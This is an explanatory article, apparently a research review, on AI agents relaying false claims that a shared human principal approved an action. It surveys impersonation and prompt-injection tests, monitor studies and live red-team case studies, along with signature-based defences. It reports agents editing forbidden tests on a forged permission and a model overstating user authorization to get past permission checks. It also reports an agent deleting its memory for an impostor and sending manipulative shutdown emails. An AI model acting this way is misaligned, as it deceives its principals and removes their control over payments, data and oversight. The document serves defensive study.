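# When an AI agent falsely claims to speak for a human whom other agents serve

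## What is happening when one agent falsely claims to speak for a human?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, chooses actions and uses software tools on someone's behalf. Its principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. Agents that serve the same person have a shared principal, and they tell each other what that person wants. A relayed approval is one agent's statement to another that the principal has approved something, such as a purchase. If the statement is false, the receiving agent may act on it and spend money or release data without any human's agreement.

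Suppose Alice heads finance at a company and three agents work for her: a planner, a purchasing agent that deals with suppliers, and a payments agent that can move money. This week Alice has approved up to $5,000 for one supplier. The purchasing agent is compromised, either because an adversary controls its messages or because it works against Alice for some other reason. It falsely tells the payments agent that she approved a payment of $9,000 to a new account. Nobody has tampered with the payments agent, but the request it receives is plausible and comes from another of Alice's agents, and Alice is not part of the conversation.

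Alice's arrangement is somewhat ahead of ordinary business practice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, consulted companies in several industries and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another by mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools, where one agent often starts several workers and divides a job among them. But agents that serve different employees also come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code, and a single line in a shared file is enough to pass on a false approval. Agents in live deployments have already acted on false claims of authority.

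Alice passes authority to her agents through a delegation chain, which is a sequence of grants from a human to an agent and on to further agents. Under a rule called attenuation, each grant should only narrow the authority or leave it unchanged. If Alice lets the planner spend $5,000 with one supplier, the planner can let another agent spend $2,000 with that supplier, but it can't let that agent spend $6,000 or pay anyone else.

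When a message asks for money, authentication establishes who sent it, and authorization establishes whether the sender has a right to the action it requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because an agent can prove its identity and still lack the authority for a particular request. The paper also distinguishes the path that authority takes from the path that information takes. The purchasing agent has an information path to the payments agent, and its false claim works only if the payments agent mistakes that path for a grant of authority from Alice.

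*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction but adds a third element, the power to trigger the action. In its example of a $100 expense claim, one agent may deliver an approval it has no right to sign, while a different agent asks the payment tool to pay. One agent can hold all of these roles, which is convenient but makes them easy to confuse.

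### One stream of text

Before the payments agent's model produces anything, ordinary software assembles its input from the company's standing instructions, Alice's orders, tool results and messages from other agents. Some of this arrives over standard protocols. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other.

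Everything a model receives, by whatever route, becomes one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and the model predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database. A programmer can send a database its command and a customer's data separately, and the engine will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. Developers can label the source of each passage and train a model to give some labels more weight, which makes mistakes less likely but does not enforce the separation. David C regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

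Some developers give their models explicit rules about whom to obey. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. Operators and users are defined by their role in the conversation, so another AI can be one. When one Claude instance directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user. The subagents' output is only input to that instance, which should treat any instructions in it as information it has no duty to follow.

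That rule is sensible, but it does not settle Alice's case, because the purchasing agent does not need to give an order. It can report that Alice approved $9,000, and an agent whose job is to carry out Alice's wishes should act on that information if it is true.

Another Anthropic rule comes closer to this case. When a user's message contains unverified text attributed to the operator, Claude should give that text only the trust it would give the user, though it can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. By that reasoning, the payments agent could accept an unverified report that Alice wants all payments frozen, but should balk at one that she wants a larger payment. This difference is useful because a false freeze usually does less harm than a false payment, although a freeze that causes a missed payroll is serious. The agent still can't tell a true request for $9,000 from a false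 one.

Alice could clear this up in seconds, but she is often absent by design when the message arrives. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes agentic systems as ones that organisations intend to run without continuous human intervention. A payments agent that rang Alice about every invoice would save her little time. It might not make her safer either, since Reid and colleagues warn that people who face a stream of approval requests begin to approve them by reflex.

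### Three false claims

The purchasing agent can put its $9,000 request in three quite different ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

1. **Impersonation.** The purchasing agent poses as Alice. It writes on a channel that the payments agent associates with her, or makes its message look like one of hers.
2. **Invented approval.** The purchasing agent writes under its own name and signs truthfully as itself. It reports that Alice approved $9,000 to the new account. She never did.
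3. **Stretched approval.** The purchasing agent starts from something Alice really approved, the $5,000, and asks for more than it covers: a larger sum, a different payee or purpose, or a payment after the week has ended.

Published accounts divide the subject differently, but the same distinctions appear in them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on how agents obtain human consent for risky actions, includes a case of impersonation, in which someone who does not own the agent claims the owner's authority in the agent's channel. In separate scenarios, the approval is genuine, but the agent changes the approved details before the action runs or reuses the approval so that an $80 payment goes through twice. Wang and colleagues add that an impersonator can also use AI-generated speech to imitate the voice of an agent's human owner.

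Now suppose the payments agent checks who sent each message, and the check is reliable. Impersonation fails, because the message did not come from Alice. (This assumes that the impersonator has not obtained Alice's own password or key. If it has, the check will report that she sent the message.)

The invented approval passes the check because the check only establishes that the purchasing agent sent the message, which nobody disputed. The payments agent still has no evidence from Alice, however certain it is about who sent the message.

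The stretched approval also passes, and there can be real evidence for it. The purchasing agent is who it says it is, and Alice did approve a payment this week. To find the fault, someone has to compare the amount, account and date she approved with those of the requested payment. Even a clear mismatch leaves some doubt, because people change their minds and suppliers change banks. The earlier approval for $5,000 shows that Alice had not authorised $9,000 at the time, but she could have done so an hour later. So the payments agent needs evidence of a new approval, not just a good explanation of why the old one no longer applies.

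### How an agent comes to be compromised

An attacker would most likely compromise an agent like the purchasing agent through prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the user and addresses the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants text in a web page, email or document that the agent will later process. A purchasing agent regularly reads material from outsiders, and an attacker could hide an instruction in a quotation, invoice or supplier website.

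An attacker can also bypass the model. Agents identify themselves to services and to each other with secret keys or tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal these when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. Anyone who has the purchasing agent's key can send messages as that agent from any computer. Attackers can also use malicious code, typically introduced through a third-party tool or component that nobody examined closely.

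An agent that misreports Alice's wishes to help it finish its task also counts as compromised, even if nobody attacked it. The same guidance notes that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, such as giving false information or hiding their intentions.

A simple mistake can produce the same message even when no agent has been compromised. Reid and colleagues describe a travel request that reaches a booking agent without a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. An agent that summarizes Alice's approval for a colleague could similarly omit the $5,000 limit.

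These causes look the same to the payments agent, but they matter more to whoever has to repair the damage. Cancelling a stolen key shuts out the thief, but an agent under prompt injection sends the false approval through the proper channel with its own valid key, so there is no stolen key to cancel. The damage also depends on what the agent could already do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task requires as a separate threat.

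### The confused deputy

Writers on agent security often call all of this the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. In it, Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write some debugging output to it. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

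Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using. He proposed using capabilities, each a single object that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to hand over a capability for that file, which the user did not have. Credentials for agents can carry authority in a similar way.

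Like Hardy's compiler, Alice's payments agent has real power and uses it for the wrong party. Reid and colleagues call this pattern, in which an agent without a permission asks one that has it, a "confused deputy". The compiler's user, though, only named a file. Nobody lied or made a claim about anyone's wishes, and the harm followed from how the permissions worked. The purchasing agent makes a false claim about Alice, who could contradict it, so checking what she said is a possible defence here that was not available in Hardy's story.

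The two can also occur in sequence. If a hidden instruction in an invoice takes over the purchasing agent, that agent is itself a confused deputy, misusing its authority on behalf of whoever wrote the invoice. It then makes a false claim to the payments agent. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will remove the weakness entirely, so he would rather restrict what a model can do once confused. He quotes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the payments agent applied this rule strictly, it could do nothing at the purchasing agent's request that the purchasing agent could not do alone, so it would pay nobody. This would block the false approval, but also every true approval relayed the same way. To let the true ones through, relayed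 approvals need evidence that the receiver can check.

### Hashes, message codes and signatures

Most of that evidence relies on three tools from cryptography. Ordinary software should check it, because a model that reads a description of a signature has not verified the signature. In the systems that Zhu and colleagues study, the payment tool does this. A tool gate is software of this kind, which sits outside the model and checks a request before the action runs.

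A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same message always yields the same hash, and changing a single digit yields one that looks unrelated. Cryptographers design these functions so that finding two messages with the same hash is infeasible. If the payments agent holds a trustworthy copy of the hash of Alice's approval, and somebody changes $5,000 to $9,000 in the text, the hash of the altered text won't match that copy. A hash doesn't identify an author, because anyone can compute one, including the purchasing agent for its own altered version.

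A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key *k*, which Alice shares with the payments agent. For a message *m*, Alice's software computes a code *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) and sends both *m* and *t*. The payments agent's software repeats the computation and compares the results. A match shows that someone with the key produced the code and that the message has not changed since. But anyone who can check a code can also make one. If Alice gave the same key to all three of her agents, the purchasing agent could produce a valid code for a $9,000 payment in her name. Sharing a different key with each agent prevents that, but an auditor still couldn't tell whether Alice or the payments agent made a given code.

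A digital signature removes this difficulty by using two keys instead of one. Alice keeps a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. Her software signs a message *m* by computing *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and anyone can check the signature by running Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which accepts or rejects. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes. Alice can therefore sign an approval once and send it through the planner and the purchasing agent, and verification will fail if either changes a word. The receiver has to know that *pk* belongs to Alice, which requires a trusted register of keys or a certificate from someone the receiver already trusts.

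A valid signature also stays valid when somebody copies it, so the signed text has to specify what Alice agreed to and for how long. Zhu and colleagues require the signed statement to specify the action, the object, the scope and a window of time, among other things, and the gate checks each against the request. These checks catch many stretched approvals. An invented approval is harder to catch because the purchasing agent has its own private key. It can write that Alice approved $9,000 and sign the statement as itself, and the signature will verify.

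## How readily do AI models believe such a claim in controlled tests?

If no tool gate checks the $9,000 request, the payments agent's model has to judge it from the text alone. Researchers have tested how language models judge such requests in simulated workplaces. Some models accepted a false claim of authority almost every time and one never did, but the tests differed a great deal.

### A false name in the user's request

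*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents on simulated jobs in news, education, finance, healthcare and law. In its impersonation tasks, a harmful request is falsely attributed to a trusted figure, such as an administrator. The researchers checked the log of tool calls and counted an attack as successful if the agents had carried out the harmful action. Each field has ten such tasks, 50 in all, so one task changes the overall success rate by two percentage points.

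The tests covered ten models on two frameworks for assembling models into teams, AutoGen and CrewAI. The AutoGen teams used one of three arrangements: a lead agent that plans and assigns the work, fixed turns, or handoffs, in which each agent picks the next. The CrewAI teams used either a lead agent or a fixed sequence. The table gives the percentage of impersonation tasks in which the attack succeeded, and a dash means there was no test.

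| Model | AutoGen, lead agent | AutoGen, fixed turns | AutoGen, handoffs | CrewAI, lead agent | CrewAI, fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82 | 70 | 90 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 88 | 92 | 64 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 98 | 94 | 74 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90 | 54 | 52 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 44 | 40 | 54 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 88 | 92 | 76 | 78 | 74 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80 | 88 | 92 | 80 | 71 |
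| Qwen3 32B | 80 | 92 | 94 | 88 | 82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78 | 86 | 84 | 78 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 94 | 92 | 6 | 24 |

For the seven models that ran on both frameworks, the attack succeeded in an average of 87% of tasks on AutoGen and 64% on CrewAI. Llama 3.1 8B accounts for a good part of that gap, because the attack's success rate against it fell from at least 84% on AutoGen to 6% and 24% on CrewAI. On harmless tasks, it made more of the necessary tool calls on CrewAI than on AutoGen, so it was not refusing everything. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute CrewAI's better safety scores to the way it assigns tasks before the work starts, though the frameworks also differ in other ways.

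The researchers believe that agents give priority to apparent authorities, but it is hard to tell how much the false name contributed because they did not report results for the same harmful requests without it. The models were compliant in general. With a lead agent on AutoGen, direct prompt injection, which needs no false name, worked about as often as impersonation. At least one published task prompt also told the agents not to ask the user for clarification, though asking would be the most sensible response to an odd payment request.

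One of the published runs is close to Alice's situation. A stranger using a senior editor's name told a news team to distribute political stories without checking the facts. The managing agent noted the risk of misinformation but still gave the job to the distribution agent, citing the editor's supposed authorization in its instructions, and the distribution agent began posting. No adversary controlled the managing agent, but it passed on the stranger's false claim as an approval, and the distribution agent was even less able to spot the problem than the manager.

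### Requests from another agent

In the impersonation tasks, the false claim starts with the user, whereas Alice's payments agent gets it from another agent. Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a compromised agent that only tried to persuade its teammates and took no harmful action itself. This attack failed with every model and arrangement, and they suggest that current agents are fairly robust to persuasion alone.

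A plain request from a peer agent can work better than the same command from a user or a document. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, built a pair of agents in which one answered a user's questions from a collection of documents and the other could run commands on a computer. They hid an instruction in one of the documents, which led the first agent to send the other a harmful command. All 18 models tested ran the command at least once when the peer agent asked. With a single agent, 17 models ran it when it came in a user's message, and 15 ran it when it appeared in a document. The three that resisted the command in the document were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

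This test measures trust in peers. Nobody told the second agent that a human had approved the command, so the result does not show that models believe false reports about what a human wants. If anything, it suggests that a compromised agent may not need such a report. For example, a purchasing agent that can get a payment just by asking has no reason to mention Alice.

The figure of 18 out of 18 also doesn't show how often each model complied. Lupinacci and colleagues ran six versions of the prompt up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. A model that complied 20% of the time would have a 98% chance of being counted as vulnerable after 18 independent runs.

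The researchers conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people, but the test setup could also explain the result. The second agent received a bare command, without the text written to persuade the first agent to pass it on. Such text may make a model more suspicious, so removing it could make the command look more innocent. The second agent's only job, moreover, was to carry out what the first one asked, and the researchers deliberately gave their agents minimal security instructions to test the models' own defences. A payments agent instructed to pay whatever the purchasing agent requests would be in the same position, whatever model it ran on.

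### When "unverified" drops out of the record

A false approval can also appear without an attacker or a compromised agent. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied a chain in which a planner proposes an action, a second agent summarizes the proposal, a memory component shortens the summary for storage, and a monitor decides whether the action may go ahead. The monitor, also a language model, receives only the stored version. Suppose the planner writes that Alice has reportedly approved a payment but that nobody has verified this. If the stored note says only "this action is authorized", the monitor cannot tell that the approval was unverified.

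Hu first tested eleven monitors on their own, using 40 actions that would be legitimate if they were really authorized and risky otherwise. One involved a $9,800 vendor invoice with no matching purchase order. Each monitor judged each action under four conditions: no claim of authorization, a claim labeled "unverified", an unlabeled claim, and a claim labeled "verified". The table gives average approval in percent. For the bottom two models, which Hu accessed through their providers' services, this is the share of approvals among five sampled answers per action. For the others, it is the probability the model assigned to approving.

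| Monitor | No claim | Claim, "unverified" | Bare claim | Claim, "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30 | 50 | 88 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75 | 9 | 98 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 5 | 60 | 61 |
| Mistral 7B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 30 | 65 | 88 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
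| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40 | 6 | 99 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 48 | 100 | 100 |

Without the "unverified" label, Llama 3.1 8B approved 60% of the actions instead of 5%, and Qwen2.5 14B approved 98% instead of 9%. Those are Hu's headline results. But the first column shows that Qwen2.5 14B approved 75% of the actions when nobody claimed anything, so the bare claim added only about 22 points, and most of the jump came from losing the caution that the label had produced. By contrast, Qwen2.5 3B approved 4% without a claim and 99% with one, even when the claim was labeled unverified.

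With all eleven monitors, a bare claim of authorization raised approval above the level with no claim. Adding the label "verified" changed approval by six points at most.

Because Hu had written the 40 actions himself, he repeated the test with nine open models on two existing collections of requests, WildGuard and ATBench. This time he added a note that a supervisor had authorized the action, which is close to a relayed approval. The note raised average approval of harmful requests in WildGuard from 15.6% to 29.8%, and of unsafe tool use in ATBench from 53.0% to 73.5%. One ATBench item was a $5,000 transfer to an external account that nobody had used before.

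Hu had two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, grade the notes with the name of the model that wrote them hidden. Summaries lost the meaning of "unverified" in 10 to 13% of cases. Memory compression lost it in 36 to 90%, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B lost it most often during compression, although it preserved the warning in 98% of cases when summarizing.

In the full chain, three monitors approved 57 to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 0 to 5% when they saw the original label. But with the label, they also rejected 47 to 100% of a set of harmless requests, none of which they rejected after the chain. The label made them more reluctant overall but didn't help them tell harmless requests from risky ones. Zhu and colleagues report a similar result for Nemotron, which in one comparison became less willing to act on both true and false claims.

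Hu tried a better summarizer, which preserved the warning's wording in 98% of notes instead of 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The better summaries tended to put the authorization first and the warning at the end, where it had less effect. Identifying who made the claim was not enough either. Qwen2.5 14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the note only attributed the report of authorization to the requester, and 16% in the same test when the note included the word "unverified".

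Hu also instructed six monitors to reject any authorization that nobody had verified. This removed the effect of the missing label on Qwen2.5 7B and 14B but made it larger on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Llama 3.1 8B began to refuse many harmless requests whose authorization was labelled "verified". The instruction can help, but an organisation would have to test it on its own model with both true and false approvals.

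As a remedy, he proposes keeping the verification status as separate data attached to the specific claim and having the monitor read it before approving anything, but he did not build such a system. He found that putting the status in a structured field within the text does not guarantee that it survives, because a summarizer can drop the field like any other text. Qwen2.5 7B kept the field in more than 80% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B kept it in 10%.

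Most of these monitors are small and old. The nine open ones in the first test have at most 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a company would be unwise to let any of them approve payments. The monitors also had to answer "approve" or "refuse" and could not ask anyone. Still, the label is lost before the monitor sees anything, so a stronger monitor would lack it too, though it might make better use of the remaining evidence.

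An agent's own memory can produce the same kind of error over time. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) compares the permissions recorded in an agent's memory with a hidden ledger of what its history permitted. It traces false permissions to memory that records a restatement of a permission as a change and fails to store real changes. In Alice's company, the payments agent's memory might replace $5,000 with $9,000 after the purchasing agent misquotes her approval. From then on, the payments agent would pay the wrong amount because it was following its own records.

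### Newer models and a forged permission

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested three much more capable models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each had to repair software that contained a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass. The standing instructions forbade any change to the tests. In one condition, the first user message included a false, unauthenticated statement, signed "principal", that a human had cleared the agent to edit the faulty test.

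With the forged permission, Claude Fable 5.1 edited the test in none of its 20 valid runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 18, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 1 of 14, though Gemini undid the edit on its next turn. These numbers are small, but Zhang used the same seven repair tasks throughout, so they can usefully be compared with the 150 valid runs without a forged permission. No model edited the test in those runs, even though in many of them the models heard that another agent had done so. The forged permission seems to have persuaded models that were not persuaded by another agent's example.

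Sol made both of its forbidden edits when it had a command line and a direct text editor. In that set-up, it seriously considered the edit in five of seven runs. With a narrower set of tools, where any change required a formatted patch, it considered the edit in one of seven runs and never made it. Zhang does not call this cause and effect, because the open tools also let the model do more. In one case, Sol went online to find the official fix for the bug, confirmed it, and then edited the forbidden test anyway. That research could not show who had written the permission.

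The models also differed in what they did after rejecting the claim. Under Zhang's stricter instructions, Fable reported the problem to a human in all 13 runs with the forged permission, while Gemini refused in seven of nine and reported it in only one. Under instructions that told the models to stop if they found a faulty test, Fable stopped without reporting it. Reporting matters nearly as much to Alice as the refusal, because if the payments agent declines the $9,000 and tells nobody, the purchasing agent remains compromised and can try something else.

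Fable's clean record may not predict how Alice's payments agent would behave. In the test, the false permission contradicted an explicit ban in higher-priority instructions, so a model could reject it without deciding whether it was true, but Alice's agent may have no rule about new accounts. The test message also claimed to come from the principal, whereas the purchasing agent would write under its own name and report what the principal had said.

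Zhang ran 42 trials in which three agents shared a message board while working on the same repair. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others typically inspected the code before accepting it. That is encouraging, but nobody planted false claims on the board, and every agent could open the same files. The payments agent can't check a report about Alice this way unless she records her approvals somewhere it can read.

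Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which covers the company's own tests before release, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization "somewhat more readily" than Claude Opus 5. The summary gives no rate. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The model that rejected every forged permission in Zhang's experiment therefore accepted unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 in Anthropic's broader audit. The two results are compatible because they come from different situations.

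While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, "sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized". These cases, together with some in which the model started subagents with permission checks switched off, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model was trying to finish the user's task. If an agent overstated its user's authorization to another agent in this way, the false claim would arise without an attacker.

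*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) studies the related question of whether agents exceed the authority their users gave them. Its simulated user has a fixed intention and gives nearly scripted answers. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that real people change their minds, give incomplete instructions and are sometimes unavailable. Exceeding one's authority is a different failure from believing a false claim, although a payments agent could do both in one payment.

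None of these experiments measures how often one of the strongest models of late 2026 acts on a peer agent's false report that their shared principal has approved something. Hu's supervisor note is the most similar to such a report, but he tested it on much weaker models. Zhang's models are the closest in ability, but they received the forged permission as a user's message.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

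The percentages measure different things. Kavathekar and colleagues count tasks in which the attack succeeded, Lupinacci and colleagues count models that failed at least once, Hu mostly averages probabilities, and Zhang counts runs. The actions also range from distributing unchecked news to editing a test file, and a model may well be more careful with some than with others.

Measured rates can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the attacks used. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks written by people against 14 models that could make payments. When the models had to decide on their own, they paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2%. Those attacks were not specifically about false authority, and a replay can't adapt to the model's answers as a live attacker would, so the gap between this rate and the roughly 80% in *TAMAS* doesn't show that models became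 hundreds of times safer. A large number of runs can also make a result look more precise than it is. In a second condition, where software outside the model checked each payment, none of 69,297 runs paid a forbidden recipient, but those runs came from only 790 attack sessions. The paper therefore gives an upper bound of 0.38% per session, far above the 0.0043% it gets by treating every run as independent.

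Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable, because the researcher changes one thing and leaves most of the rest alone. In Hu's experiment, a bare claim of authorization raised the monitors' approval of the same actions. In Zhang's, the only forbidden edits in the main set of tasks came after a forged permission. In *TAMAS*, Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance rate went from 94% to 6% when the framework and team arrangement changed, so a company can't assume a model's acceptance rate in one system will hold in another.

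A low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model can recognize false claims either. Hu's monitors show that a model can reject false approvals by rejecting nearly everything, and a payments agent that did this would be safe but useless to Alice. To find out whether the agent can tell true reports of her approval from false ones, a tester would have to send it both in the same words, then count the payments it made on false reports and those it refused on true ones. If the agent has no evidence beyond the identical words, it can only guess.

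## What has happened in live deployments?

An agent in daily use can judge a request by more than its wording. It can see which account sent the message, look up earlier conversations and often ask its owner. People who want to fool it also have more freedom, because they can watch it refuse and then try something else.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents in a laboratory in February 2026 and let twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks. They encouraged the researchers to try to break the agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat services, memory, scheduled tasks and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and unrestricted use of the command line, and could rewrite any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Owners, other participants and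 some of the other agents reached it by email or Discord, a group chat service. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### The false owner

Ash belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another participant kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users, until Ash refused to deal with that person and said such requests should go to Chris. The participant then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because a Discord account keeps the same ID when its display name changes, and Ash noticed that the ID wasn't Chris's.

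The same person then wrote to Ash under the same false name in a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. Ash judged mainly by the display name and tone, and accepted the person as Chris. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people it had dealt with. It also accepted a new name and a new administrator. The damage was real, but Ash was a laboratory agent, and the published logs include its recovery.

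The check that exposed the impostor the first time would have worked the second time, because the ID belongs to the account, not the channel. Nothing made Ash repeat it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions so that the agent can compare IDs in every channel, but they note that this only works on platforms with stable IDs. The model could also still skip the comparison, as Ash did. Software that compared the IDs before passing an order to the agent would make the comparison every time.

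Nine days later, after the two weeks had ended, one of the researchers posed as Chris again by the same method. The impostor reported an emergency, accused a man named Haman Harasha of planning to harm Chris and all Jews, and told Ash to warn as many people and agents as it could. Haman Harasha is the name of the villain in the Book of Esther, so the accusation probably defamed nobody. Ash emailed its full contact list and others. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but Moltbook had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, participants were asking about the message. According to a label on the published log, Ash contacted 52 or more agents.

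A person did the impersonating in both cases, but the second was much closer to Alice's problem. The people and agents on Ash's list received a message that really did come from Ash, so checking the sender would not have revealed a problem. Ash did not intend to deceive anyone. It had accepted a false claim about its owner's wishes and passed it on under its own name. Shapira and colleagues report that human recipients asked questions, but they describe no action by any agent that got the warning, so the experiment showed a false claim spreading without establishing what it could have led to.

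### Control without impersonation

Another participant gained lasting influence over Ash through a shared document that Ash treated as a set of rules and the participant could still edit. Ash refused to follow the planted rules about half the time, but the participant reworded them after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It removed people from the Discord server and sent another agent, Flux, six manipulative emails intended to make Flux shut down. It also shared the link to the document with other agents unprompted.

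By then Ash was a compromised agent writing to its peers, much like Alice's purchasing agent. Shapira and colleagues describe the emails as attempts and don't report that Flux shut down, but the removals from the server did happen.

In many cases, people didn't need a false name to get what they asked for. Doug and Mira ran most of the commands that strangers requested, as long as the request didn't look openly harmful. Ash gave a participant who said the matter was urgent a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and later the full text of nine. Similarly, Lupinacci and colleagues found in tests of pairs of agents that an agent often complied with a plain request from a peer.

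A participant introduced himself to Jarvis under his own name, mentioned Jarvis's owner, and said that a team would be emailing the agent about a project. Jarvis then gave him emails that contained a Social Security number and a bank account number. It had previously refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but it did not remove the number from the emails. The researchers had invented both the owner and his details, so nobody lost anything. Of the sixteen published cases, this is the closest to the purchasing agent's claim about the $9,000, because the participant was honest about who he was but left Jarvis with a false impression of what its owner wanted.

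### Two agents that said no

The agents Doug and Mira had a different owner, Andy. A participant emailed both from his own address, claimed to be Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. He told them to stop listening to the "fake Andy" until he had recovered the accounts. Both agents identified this as attempted manipulation and refused.

The agents were right, but they checked poorly. They asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy's account answered that he was still himself, and they took this as proof. Anyone who had stolen the account would have given the same answer. The agents then congratulated each other on catching the trick, but their agreement added little evidence because they all relied on the same Discord account.

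Shapira and colleagues are rather hard on the two agents. An agent choosing between a familiar account and an unfamiliar email address has good reason to prefer the account, and most human assistants would have done the same. The agents' mistake was to treat this reasonable preference as a settled fact. Mira did list a real theft of the account as one possibility, but neither agent worked out what would follow from it. When the participant offered a photograph or answers to personal questions, Doug objected that accepting them would let the participant decide what counts as proof. That reasoning is sound, but it would also have shut out the real Andy if he had lost his account.

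Alice could face the same problem. If someone stole her account, a payments agent that trusted only that account would obey the thief and turn her away. She would need to have arranged a second way of identifying herself beforehand, because any new form of proof she offered during the theft would look like part of an attack.

On the same day, a participant separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file and show the contents of certain directories. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later, Andy told both of them to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the participant was trying the same approach on both of them. Mira asked Andy for guidance, accepted the warning and said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no lasting entry about this in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have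 remembered it.

That exchange involved no impersonation and is the most encouraging one in the paper. But agents that can share honest warnings can also spread false ones. Ash's message about Haman Harasha also warned other agents about a supposedly dangerous person. A recipient who knew only that a fellow agent had sent a warning would have had trouble telling Doug's from Ash's.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

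These are case studies, and Shapira and colleagues write that they did not set out to estimate how often agents fail. They argue, correctly, that one concrete example is enough to show that a weakness exists, but that doesn't tell Alice how worried she should be. Several researchers tried to pose as Ash's owner and failed before one of them found a way. The paper does not record every failed attempt, so nobody can work out a success rate.

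Some attacks described in the paper failed. A participant sent an agent fake system settings and official-looking tags meant to switch off its restrictions, in more than 14 variations, and the agent rejected all of them. It also refused to spread a fake system announcement to other agents. Ash, which twice believed someone posing as Chris, refused to forge the sender's address on an email even when a participant presented the task as a harmless technical challenge.

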